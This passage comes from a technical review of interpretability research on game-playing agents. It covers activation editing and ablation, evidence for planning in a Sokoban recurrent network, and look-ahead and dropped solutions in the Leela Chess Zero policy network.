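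*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze study, examines an agent that plays Heist, a maze game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key and finally a gem. Setting an activation to a high value at one location could redirect this agent too, but most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer changed the agent's usual first target from the blue key (93% of runs) to the green one (94%). The author acknowledges that this may not work through the agent's normal way of choosing targets.

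Edits that used values the network normally produces gave better evidence than the high-value edits. Activations were strongly negative in regions the agent still had to visit, and they rose to nearly zero once it had collected the object there. In a maze with four arms, setting the activations in three arms to zero sent the agent to the fourth every time, even though all the paths remained open. Zero activations are still unusual in those three arms, because they contain objects the agent has not collected.

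### Redundancy can hide a used component

An agent may normally use a component even if ablating it has little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer's effect increased and partly made up for the loss. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, because changes elsewhere make up the other 0.3. Measuring only the change in the final score would therefore underestimate the head's normal contribution by more than half.

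It is tempting to describe this as a backup that switches on when a part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a simpler explanation in models judging whether statements are true. They measured how much of a component's signal remained on a scale λ, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later unit to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

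E(λ) = own + γλ

For example, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −2 would normally contribute 1 − 2 = −1, which counts against the correct answer. At λ = 0, it would contribute +1. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, even though the change looks like compensation. Of the 81 later units examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These units were selected for their association with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other units.

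The scale also shows why different ablations can disagree. Suppose a component has the value 4 on a true statement and 0 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero gives λ = −1, which replaces the true statement's value with the false one's. If the values are 10 and 6, the difference is the same, but zero corresponds to λ = −4, far outside the range between the two statements' values.

Experimenters studying the maze network should ablate channels together as well as singly. Eleven channels have 2,047 possible combinations, so experimenters usually need a search strategy. The Heist study started with a large set of channels, removed channels from the set one by one, and found that editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of any chosen region.

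### One action or the whole episode

The 40% figure for the maze network describes a single decision. If the experimenter edited the activations only at the decision square, the mouse might take one step towards the wrong branch, then turn back on the next step when the network ran normally. To learn where the mouse ends up, the experimenter has to decide whether to keep the edit in place after that square, then rerun the episode so that every changed action produces new observations.

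A model that does well on single steps can still fail over whole episodes. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move a camera to a target viewpoint. The model chose the expert's action in 72.1% of situations taken from expert runs. But when it had to make about 30 decisions in a row by itself, it succeeded in only 9.4% of episodes, because small errors led it into situations its training had not covered.

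Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested an ablation on language models playing ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players exchanged messages and then chose action A or B. The researchers found a direction in the activations that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones. They removed it by projection each time a model chose an action, and let the game continue from the resulting choices.

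In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating this direction at layer 22 raised the rate at which players changed their action between rounds from 6% to 70%. The model was alternating confidently rather than choosing at random, since the average entropy of its choices was 0.125, compared with a maximum of 0.693 for two actions.

A test on recorded games could easily miss such a pattern. Suppose the ablation makes a player choose the opposite of its previous action. If the recorded history is A, A, A, A, the ablated player will choose B every time, which looks like a steady preference for B. If its own choices enter the history, it will alternate between A and B. Lorè and colleagues did not compare their ablation with the removal of random directions, so removing other directions might have a similar effect.

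A single edit to a network with memory can have lasting effects. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026; not the Liu and Chen mentioned above) studied a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change. The model predicted the motion of two colliding discs and had a recurrent state of 192 numbers. They edited this state once to represent a change in one disc's velocity, then let the network predict 12 further steps with no new input.

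The edit used four directions found by comparing the network's states with and without a velocity change in 1,024 examples. It passed if the edited disc followed its new course without unwanted changes to the rest of the scene. The edit passed in scenes with collisions in all three newly trained networks, and in scenes without collisions in two of them. Random edits of the same size failed in all three. After one step, only about 2% to 3% of the edit's influence remained within the original four directions, so continuing to measure only those directions would have missed most of its effect.

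The controls are essential because the basic test alone was too lenient to show that editing a disc's position worked. The intended edit passed this test in all three networks used for development, but so did a random edit and making no edit.

Whole-episode tests can also show which part of an agent's memory is sufficient for a task. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) took the recurrent state of an agent that had already worked out a navigation task and restored it at the start of a new episode. The agent then typically settled on the solution after about 50 steps instead of 250. It did so just as quickly when the restored state kept only a selected set of directions and the rest were randomised. The selected directions are therefore sufficient, but the others might normally hold a second copy of the same information.

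An edit kept in place for a whole episode may be right at one moment and wrong at another. A robot steered to keep its arm high, for instance, may clear an obstacle but be unable to put an object down. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robot policies completed 71.37% of tasks without steering. Strong steering at a fixed strength reduced this to as little as 1.8%, while a controller that adjusted the strength as the robot moved kept success close to the original level. A collapse in success under constant steering may therefore reflect bad timing, and does not by itself show that the task depends on the steered neurons.

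## Planning in an agent that plays Sokoban

An agent can store and follow a route without having considered any alternative, so even a successful intervention does not establish that it plans. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has become a common test case for claims that an agent plans. Researchers have applied behavioural tests, probes, interventions and weight analysis to closely related versions of one model-free network that plays it.

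### What counts as planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and they must influence what it does. A mouse that stores one route to the cheese and follows it meets the first and third conditions but not the second.

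This definition is looser than the usual one in reinforcement learning, which requires an explicit world model for predicting the effects of actions. MuZero, for example, learns such a model and uses it to run a search. A model-free agent cannot meet that requirement, whatever happens inside its network. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way, and they point out that definitions in classical AI and neuroscience are similar. But it is unclear how little an agent can do and still count as predicting consequences. For example, a network that has merely learned not to push boxes into corners could be said to predict that a cornered box will stay there.

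Other researchers define planning differently. Guez, Mirza and colleagues define it by behaviour alone in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They expect a planning agent to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and improve when it has more time to think. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value.

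### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the agent moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have an 8 by 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. The agent receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty at every step.

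A board with one box is enough to show the difficulty. Walls surround this one on all sides:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | agent | | |
| **2** | | box | | |
| **3** | | | wall | wall |
| **4** | | | | target |

The agent can solve the level in six moves. It pushes the box down twice, to b4, then walks left and down to a4 and pushes the box right twice. If it starts by pushing the box right twice instead, the box ends up on d2, against the outer wall. The agent can't get to the right of the box to push it back, and the wall at d3 blocks the way down, so the level can no longer be solved.

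Guez and colleagues designed the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is a recurrent network whose state consists of grids of numbers, which it updates by convolution. The most studied version has three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each, and every channel has one activation per square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each convolution covers 3 by 3 squares, so detailed information travels one square at a time, although a pooled summary of each layer reaches the whole board. Nothing in the design makes the network simulate moves or compare routes.

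### Behaviour and thinking steps

Guez and colleagues trained several networks on 900,000 levels and tested them on new levels. I2A, one of the networks they compared, has a built-in component for simulating future moves.

| Network | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep convolutional network, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
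| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without grids | 5% | 74% |

The DRC also generalised to levels with more boxes than it had seen in training. Its performance fell by 3.5% with seven boxes instead of four, compared with a published drop of 34% for I2A.

The most suggestive result came from thinking steps, in which the experimenter holds the agent still at the start of a level while its network keeps running on the same observation. With up to ten thinking steps, the DRC solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, while the recurrent network without grids did not improve. In a separately trained DRC, Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps and a slight decline beyond 16.

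Bush and colleagues then built levels that become unsolvable if the agent makes an obvious first push. One box and target are at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2 without any thinking steps, but it needed three thinking steps to solve at least half of those with a corridor of length 14.

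A network that searched backwards from the far end of the corridor would produce this result. But any computation that passes information from square to square would also take longer in a longer corridor, whether or not it compared alternatives. The result therefore supports a gradual computation that helps the agent avoid traps, but it does not establish planning as Bush and colleagues define it.

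The agent also seems to have learned to give itself thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. Most of these cycles begin within the first five steps of a level. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced individual cycles with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, these agents stood still more, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant.

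### A plan made of arrows

Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network by probing for two properties of each square. Agent approach direction is the direction in which the agent will move when it next enters the square. Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either property is "never" if the agent won't make such a move. On the small board, the correct box push directions at the start trace the box's route. They are "down" at b2 and b3, "right" at b4 and c4, and "never" everywhere else.

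One set of probes read only the 32 activations that one layer holds for a single square, and another read the activations for the 3 by 3 squares around it. The researchers fitted the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. The baselines were probes of the same two sizes on the observation. These are the macro F1 scores for the second layer, computed from the scores they report for each direction:

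| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Observation, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Activations, 3 by 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The one-square baseline is weak, because b3 is an empty floor square whether or not a box will cross it. The baseline that uses 3 by 3 squares is a more informative comparison, and the activations at a single square predict that square's future much better than it does. Adding the neighbours' activations helps only a little. The network has therefore gathered information from farther away and stored it at the square it concerns.

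The agent's plan seems to be organised by place rather than by time. If the network stored a list of moves, a probe should be able to predict the action it will take in, say, five steps. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer to predict each of the next ten actions, and these did only slightly better than the observation baseline.

Thinking steps also help to rule out a simpler explanation of the probe scores. Over 1,000 episodes, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. The decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what the agent went on to do. The board did not change during this time, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

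The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker at this stage. Bush and colleagues showed examples in which the decoded route first ran through a passage where the agent could not push the box, then switched to a longer route that worked. In other examples, the plan sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to avoid it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. These are selected examples on hand-made levels, and a network could revise a poor first guess without comparing it with anything.

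### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues next edited the arrows, using 200 levels of each of two types. In one type, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, it can push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had set off that way. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

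| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors, scaled to a similar length, were surprisingly successful at redirecting the agent. Their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points at the third layer across five sets of vectors. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to push the agent onto the only other path. Random vectors at the third layer almost never redirected a box, so the 80.6% result for boxes is stronger evidence than the 98.8% result for the agent's path.

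Another experiment improved the agent's play, which is harder to explain as a mere disturbance to the network. Bush and colleagues built 200 more corridor levels, all of which the agent failed without thinking steps. Adding one arrow that represented the agent stepping into the corridor let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The edit supplied information that the network normally needed extra time to compute.

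The plan was harder to change on ordinary difficult levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the direction stored at a box's current square, the box moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck. When they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. The agent also usually returned to a better plan once they stopped editing. An agent that evaluates plans would be expected to resist bad ones. However, the researchers note that editing one square leaves contradictory information on the others, which could also explain the failures.

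### Path channels

A probe combines many activations, so it does not show which parts of the network hold the plan or how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels in the network from the 2024 paper and found they could read most of them without a probe. In a path channel, a high activation on a square means a box or the agent will move from that square in the channel's direction. For example, one channel is active wherever the agent will push a box to the right.

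The researchers classified 59 channels as path channels. Of these, 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent and 29 combine several directions. The network's other 37 channels include some for the next action, some for the positions of objects, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This split lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves to a short-term channel.

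To test the classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step but left the channels active, so the network could recompute what it could from the observation and the remaining channels. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

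They then edited the channels directly and compared the results with those of the earlier probes, counting a case as a success if they could induce any alternative action:

| Edited activations | Success |
|---|---|
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Box movement, using path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |
| Agent movement, using path channels | 53.2% |
| Box and agent movement, using path channels | 88.1% |
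| Next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That seems too strong for box movements, where the two methods differ by less than four points and their margins of error overlap. The advantage over probes is much clearer for agent movements. The 99.7% result shows how the network passes on its chosen move, but it is weak evidence about planning because these channels hold only the next action.

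### How the network builds a route

Since each path channel has a known meaning, the researchers could read part of the algorithm from the weights that connect the channels. A push to the right moves a box one square to the right, so the kernels (the small sets of weights used in convolution) spread activation in a "right" channel to the next square on the right. They also spread it to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which allows a route to turn. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

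This hand calculation on the small board shows how these parts work together. It keeps only one "down" channel and one "right" channel, and extends every route by one square per round.

1. At the start, the box activates both "down" and "right" at b2. The target activates "right" at c4, because a push to the right from there would put a box on d4. A box can't arrive from above, since d3 is a wall.
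2. In the first round, the route down spreads from b2 to b3, and the route right spreads from b2 to c2. The route from the target spreads backwards from c4 to b4.
3. In the second round, the two halves of one route meet, because a push down from b3 puts the box on b4, where "right" is already active. The other route reaches d2, where walls block both a further push right and a push down. The walls produce negative activations there.
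4. In the third and fourth rounds, the kernels carry the negative values back to c2 and then b2. "Right" weakens at b2, while the completed route supports "down".
5. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. "Down" therefore switches off what remains of "right" at b2, and the agent pushes the box down.

The real network has graded activations and several channels for each direction, and it extends the routes of all the boxes at once. But Taufeeque and colleagues tested the two main steps of this account separately. On a 20 by 20 level, they made the negative activations near a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then made the same change in cases from 512 levels where a planned move had weakened sharply next to a negative activation. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and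 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as competition between directions. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels through which two directions suppress each other left both routes active.

### Whether this is search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no evidence that it held several plans at once or had a way to choose between them. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and the benefit of thinking time did not correlate with how much work a standard search algorithm needed for the same level. The 2025 paper filled two of these gaps by showing that competing routes can be active together and that mutual suppression selects one.

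The network evaluates something narrower than the return. The researchers set its starting state so that a 13-square route and a 7-square route each needed two more squares to reach the target, and the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one. The network seems to prefer the route that connects first, or the one that connects most strongly if both connect at the same time. This usually produces short routes because they take fewer rounds to complete, but the network does not appear to calculate and compare route lengths.

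The network therefore meets the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, if checking that a route is unobstructed and reaches a target counts as evaluating its consequences. It has no separate world model, but its kernels contain part of one because they encode where each push would move a box. Someone who reserves "planning" for comparing predicted returns could accept all the experimental results and still deny that the network plans. That disagreement is mostly about the word, but the narrower description, that the network checks whether a route is clear and reaches a target, is more useful for prediction because it correctly implies that the agent can be made to take the longer route.

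### Larger boards and other training runs

The original network works on only one board size, because its final layers need a fixed number of activations. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a small readout of the next action, so that the rest of the network could run on larger boards. The modified network solved long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had.

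The path channels showed why larger levels failed. Activation faded as a route grew, and on a 40 by 40 level the plan could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update the recurrent state by 1.2, and the network then solved that level, along with zigzags up to 25 by 25. (The main text of the 2025 paper gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop with 1.4.)

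The account led to a repair that worked far outside the training conditions, which is good evidence for it. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update the state, which suggests that the path channels are not the whole explanation.

The researchers also examined four more networks trained from different seeds, this time labelling the channels automatically. On the original network, the automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones for box and agent channels, with an F1 of 73.7%. All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels and similar kernels for extending routes, and most showed the same pattern of suppression between directions. The researchers did not repeat the ablations on these networks.

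### What the grid made easier

The account best explains how the network finds a route for a single box. Sokoban is hard largely because boxes obstruct each other, so the order of the pushes matters. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. They also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change the network's plan for no apparent reason.

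The DRC's grid-shaped memory made its plans unusually easy to find. Each activation belongs to a square, and each push affects only neighbouring squares, so Bush and colleagues could guess that the plan for a square would be stored at that square. Boxes and targets are also obvious places to start a route. If a network's memory were a single list of numbers, a researcher would have to probe whole layers without knowing where to look. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that their local probes would not suit every agent.

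The grid may also have made planning easier to learn. Convolution shares weights across squares, so a network that learns to extend a route by one square can do so anywhere on the board. The recurrent network without grids solved far fewer levels and gained nothing from thinking steps, which suggests that it had not learned a comparable procedure. These experiments cannot separate the grid's effect on learning to plan from its effect on how easily plans can be read, because the network without grids, whose plans would be harder to read, also behaved less like a planner.

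Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in DRCs with other numbers of layers and ticks. They also found them in a ResNet, where the probes for box movements improved over roughly the first ten of 24 blocks. Recurrence is therefore not essential. But the ResNet also keeps one set of activations per square until its final layers, so finding arrows there does not show whether the grid is essential. A stronger test would use an agent that performs as well as the DRC, improves when given thinking steps and has no grid in its memory.

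## Look-ahead in chess networks and its limits

In chess, unlike Sokoban, an opponent chooses half of the future moves, and one move can affect squares on the far side of the board. Most research on planning in chess networks has used Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its network shows signs of look-ahead, which here means representing later moves in a line of play and using them to choose the first one. Yet in thousands of positions, the network represents the winning line but still ranks a worse move higher.

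### Leela's network and how it learns

The most studied version is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and a vector of 768 activations for each square. Each head computes a 64 by 64 table of weights, where each entry sets how much one square's vector receives from another's. After the last layer, the network computes a logit for each move from the vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A separate value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) argues that this design makes activations easy to attribute to particular squares, much as the grid did in Sokoban.

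Training data come from games the engine plays against itself. Before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. From a position s, the search next explores the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the probability the policy assigns to the move, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. N(s) is the total over all moves. Q(s, a) is the average estimated result after the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and c sets how much the policy matters.

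Suppose c is 2 and the search has tried a quiet move 90 times and a sacrifice 10 times. The policy gives the quiet move a probability of 0.60, and its average result is 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 2 × 0.60 × 10/91, or 0.23. The sacrifice has a probability of 0.05 but an average result of 0.50, so it scores 0.59, and the search tries it next. Training then moves the policy's probabilities towards each move's share of the tries, and the value estimate towards the final result of the game.

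Leela is a reinforcement learning system in the sense that nobody labels the good moves. The result of each game serves as the reward, and the search uses value estimates learned from those results to produce better training targets for the policy. The network studied here learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network, not by itself. The researchers mostly study its policy without any search, so the look-ahead they describe has to happen within a single pass through the network.

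### Three lines of evidence

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning first move and a known best line for both players. They numbered the moves of both sides in a single sequence, so the network plays the 1st and 3rd moves and its opponent plays the 2nd. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

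To exclude puzzles that simple rules of thumb would solve, they dropped any in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. They also kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

Activation patching required a second, "corrupted" board for each puzzle. A program added a pawn, removed one, or moved another piece to an empty square, which gave a few hundred candidates per puzzle. The researchers kept those that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but barely changed the small network's. From these they chose the board that changed the small network's move probabilities least. The difference between the two boards should then matter mainly to computations that Leela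 performs and the small network does not.

They patched in activations from the corrupted board one square and one layer at a time and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)). In layer 10, patching the square where the 3rd move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares that were neither the changed square nor the landing square of the 1st or 3rd move lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

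The second line of evidence concerns how this information reaches the 1st move. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often passes information from the 3rd move's landing square to the 1st move's. Setting the attention entry linking these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the researchers stopped the heads for the 3rd move's piece from carrying information out of that move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, which suggests that the network works out some consequences of the 3rd move.

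Finally, a probe trained to predict the 3rd move from the landing square of the 1st was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network. A probe on the smaller trained network would be a stricter baseline, since that network has learned common chess patterns but can't solve these puzzles.

The three results support each other, but they mostly describe one kind of position. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the other puzzles, where the single entry in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per puzzle, so the results do not show that the network compares alternatives.

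### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the 5th and 7th moves and sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. The label 112 means the first two moves land on one square and the 3rd on another, as in the knight sacrifice above. In a 123 puzzle, all three land on different squares.

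The evidence for the 5th move depends heavily on this pattern. Patching its landing square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures on the square the network has just moved to, twice in a row. It had a moderate effect in 11234 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles, where the 5th move captures a piece that has just arrived. For the 7th move, patching had small effects, and a probe for the landing square did only slightly better than one on an untrained network. "Seven moves ahead" is therefore the furthest look-ahead Cruz could detect, counting both players' moves and including the one about to be played.

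L12H12 has its largest effect in puzzles where the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it does not. A general procedure for simulating moves would not obviously need this division, so the network may instead have learned a collection of tactical patterns. However, L12H12 responds to similar patterns at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, which suggests a mechanism that the network can reuse along a line. Cruz concludes that these experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

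To study how the network handles alternative lines, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where it gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and each move led to a fairly forced line. Only about 600 qualified. Patching the landing square of the 3rd move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is good evidence that the network represents both lines at once, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so making one first move less likely automatically makes the other more likely.

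### Reading the policy layer by layer

The network was right or nearly right on all these puzzles. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at its failures using the logit lens, a method first applied to language models. The lens feeds an intermediate layer's activations into the network's output stage, which gives the move probabilities the network would produce if the later layers contributed nothing.

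Leela's design makes this harder than usual. Each layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. With α as a fixed number, the two steps are

h′ₗ = Norm(α hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁))

hₗ = Norm(α h′ₗ + FeedForward(h′ₗ))

Norm rescales the whole vector, so the output stage normally receives activations that have been through every rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore read layer k by setting the attention and feed-forward terms of all later layers to zero while keeping their rescaling.

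An output stage trained on the last layer might produce nonsense when applied to an earlier one. To check, the researchers had the policies from different layers play each other. The estimated rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 at layer 5, then only to 1,117 by layer 11, before climbing quickly to 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 at layer 14, the last. So the intermediate layers' outputs do contain information about good moves. But the move rankings in the early and middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking, so the late layers reorder the moves and do not just increase the certainty of an earlier ranking.

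One puzzle shows what can happen in that last step. Black can sacrifice the queen on b1 and give checkmate on the next turn. These are the lens readings for the sacrifice and for a quiet pawn move to b5:

| Layer | Queen sacrifice | Pawn to b5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27.7% | 26.6% |
| 11 | 40.5% | 35.8% |
| 12 | 41.8% | 33.6% |
| 13 | 57.0% | 8.9% |
| 14 (actual output) | 36.0% | 36.1% |

The network chooses the pawn move by a tiny margin. Its value output gives Black a 99.3% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.2% after the pawn move.

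### Solutions that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" when the correct first move is the network's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Selecting puzzles in nearly the same way as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, to ensure that it could follow the winning line after it had begun.

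In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one. Almost half of the solutions end in checkmate. The value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's choice in 97.0% of cases, but this comparison requires playing each move first. In the starting position, the value output gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%, so it also misses most of these wins.

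With 15 intermediate readings per puzzle, the correct move could sometimes come out on top by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects, and the probe predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They then took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was on top at layer 13. They removed entries from the attention tables and counted how often the correct move lost first place:

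| Entries removed | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
| Look-ahead entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Look-ahead entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| Strongest other entry in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

Look-ahead therefore contributes to many of the dropped solutions. In the remaining 55.6% of these puzzles, the correct move remained the network's top choice without either entry. The information may have travelled by other routes, or the network may have recognised the move without looking ahead. According to the abstract, the tests rule out a failure of the look-ahead algorithm, but these figures do not support that claim for every puzzle.

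### Having an algorithm and acting on it

Earlier experiments on agents tended to treat an intervention that changes behaviour as the last step in showing that a computation matters. The forgotten puzzles show that a computation can affect the output without determining it. In one of them, removing the L12H12 entry cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, but the network chose a different move even with the entry intact. A researcher who knew only about the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the correct move.

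In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have displaced it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used the Stockfish 8 evaluation terms that McGrath and colleagues had probed for in AlphaZero. For each layer, they averaged the change each legal move makes to a term, weighted by the move's probability. If a layer gave 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety would be 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10, or 11 points. In 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games, the earlier layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while the late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

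To test whether this shift displaces correct moves, the researchers computed the direction in activation space that most increases a given preference, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added a multiple of this direction to the vector of every square. The best setting, applied at layer 13, weakened the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Choosing the setting on half of the puzzles and testing it on the other half gave almost the same result. With this setting, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles outside the general set.

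### Does steering release a solution or add one?

A push towards aggression might make the network choose checks, captures and sacrifices more often, regardless of what it had computed. Since 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with one of these moves, this change alone could solve many puzzles.

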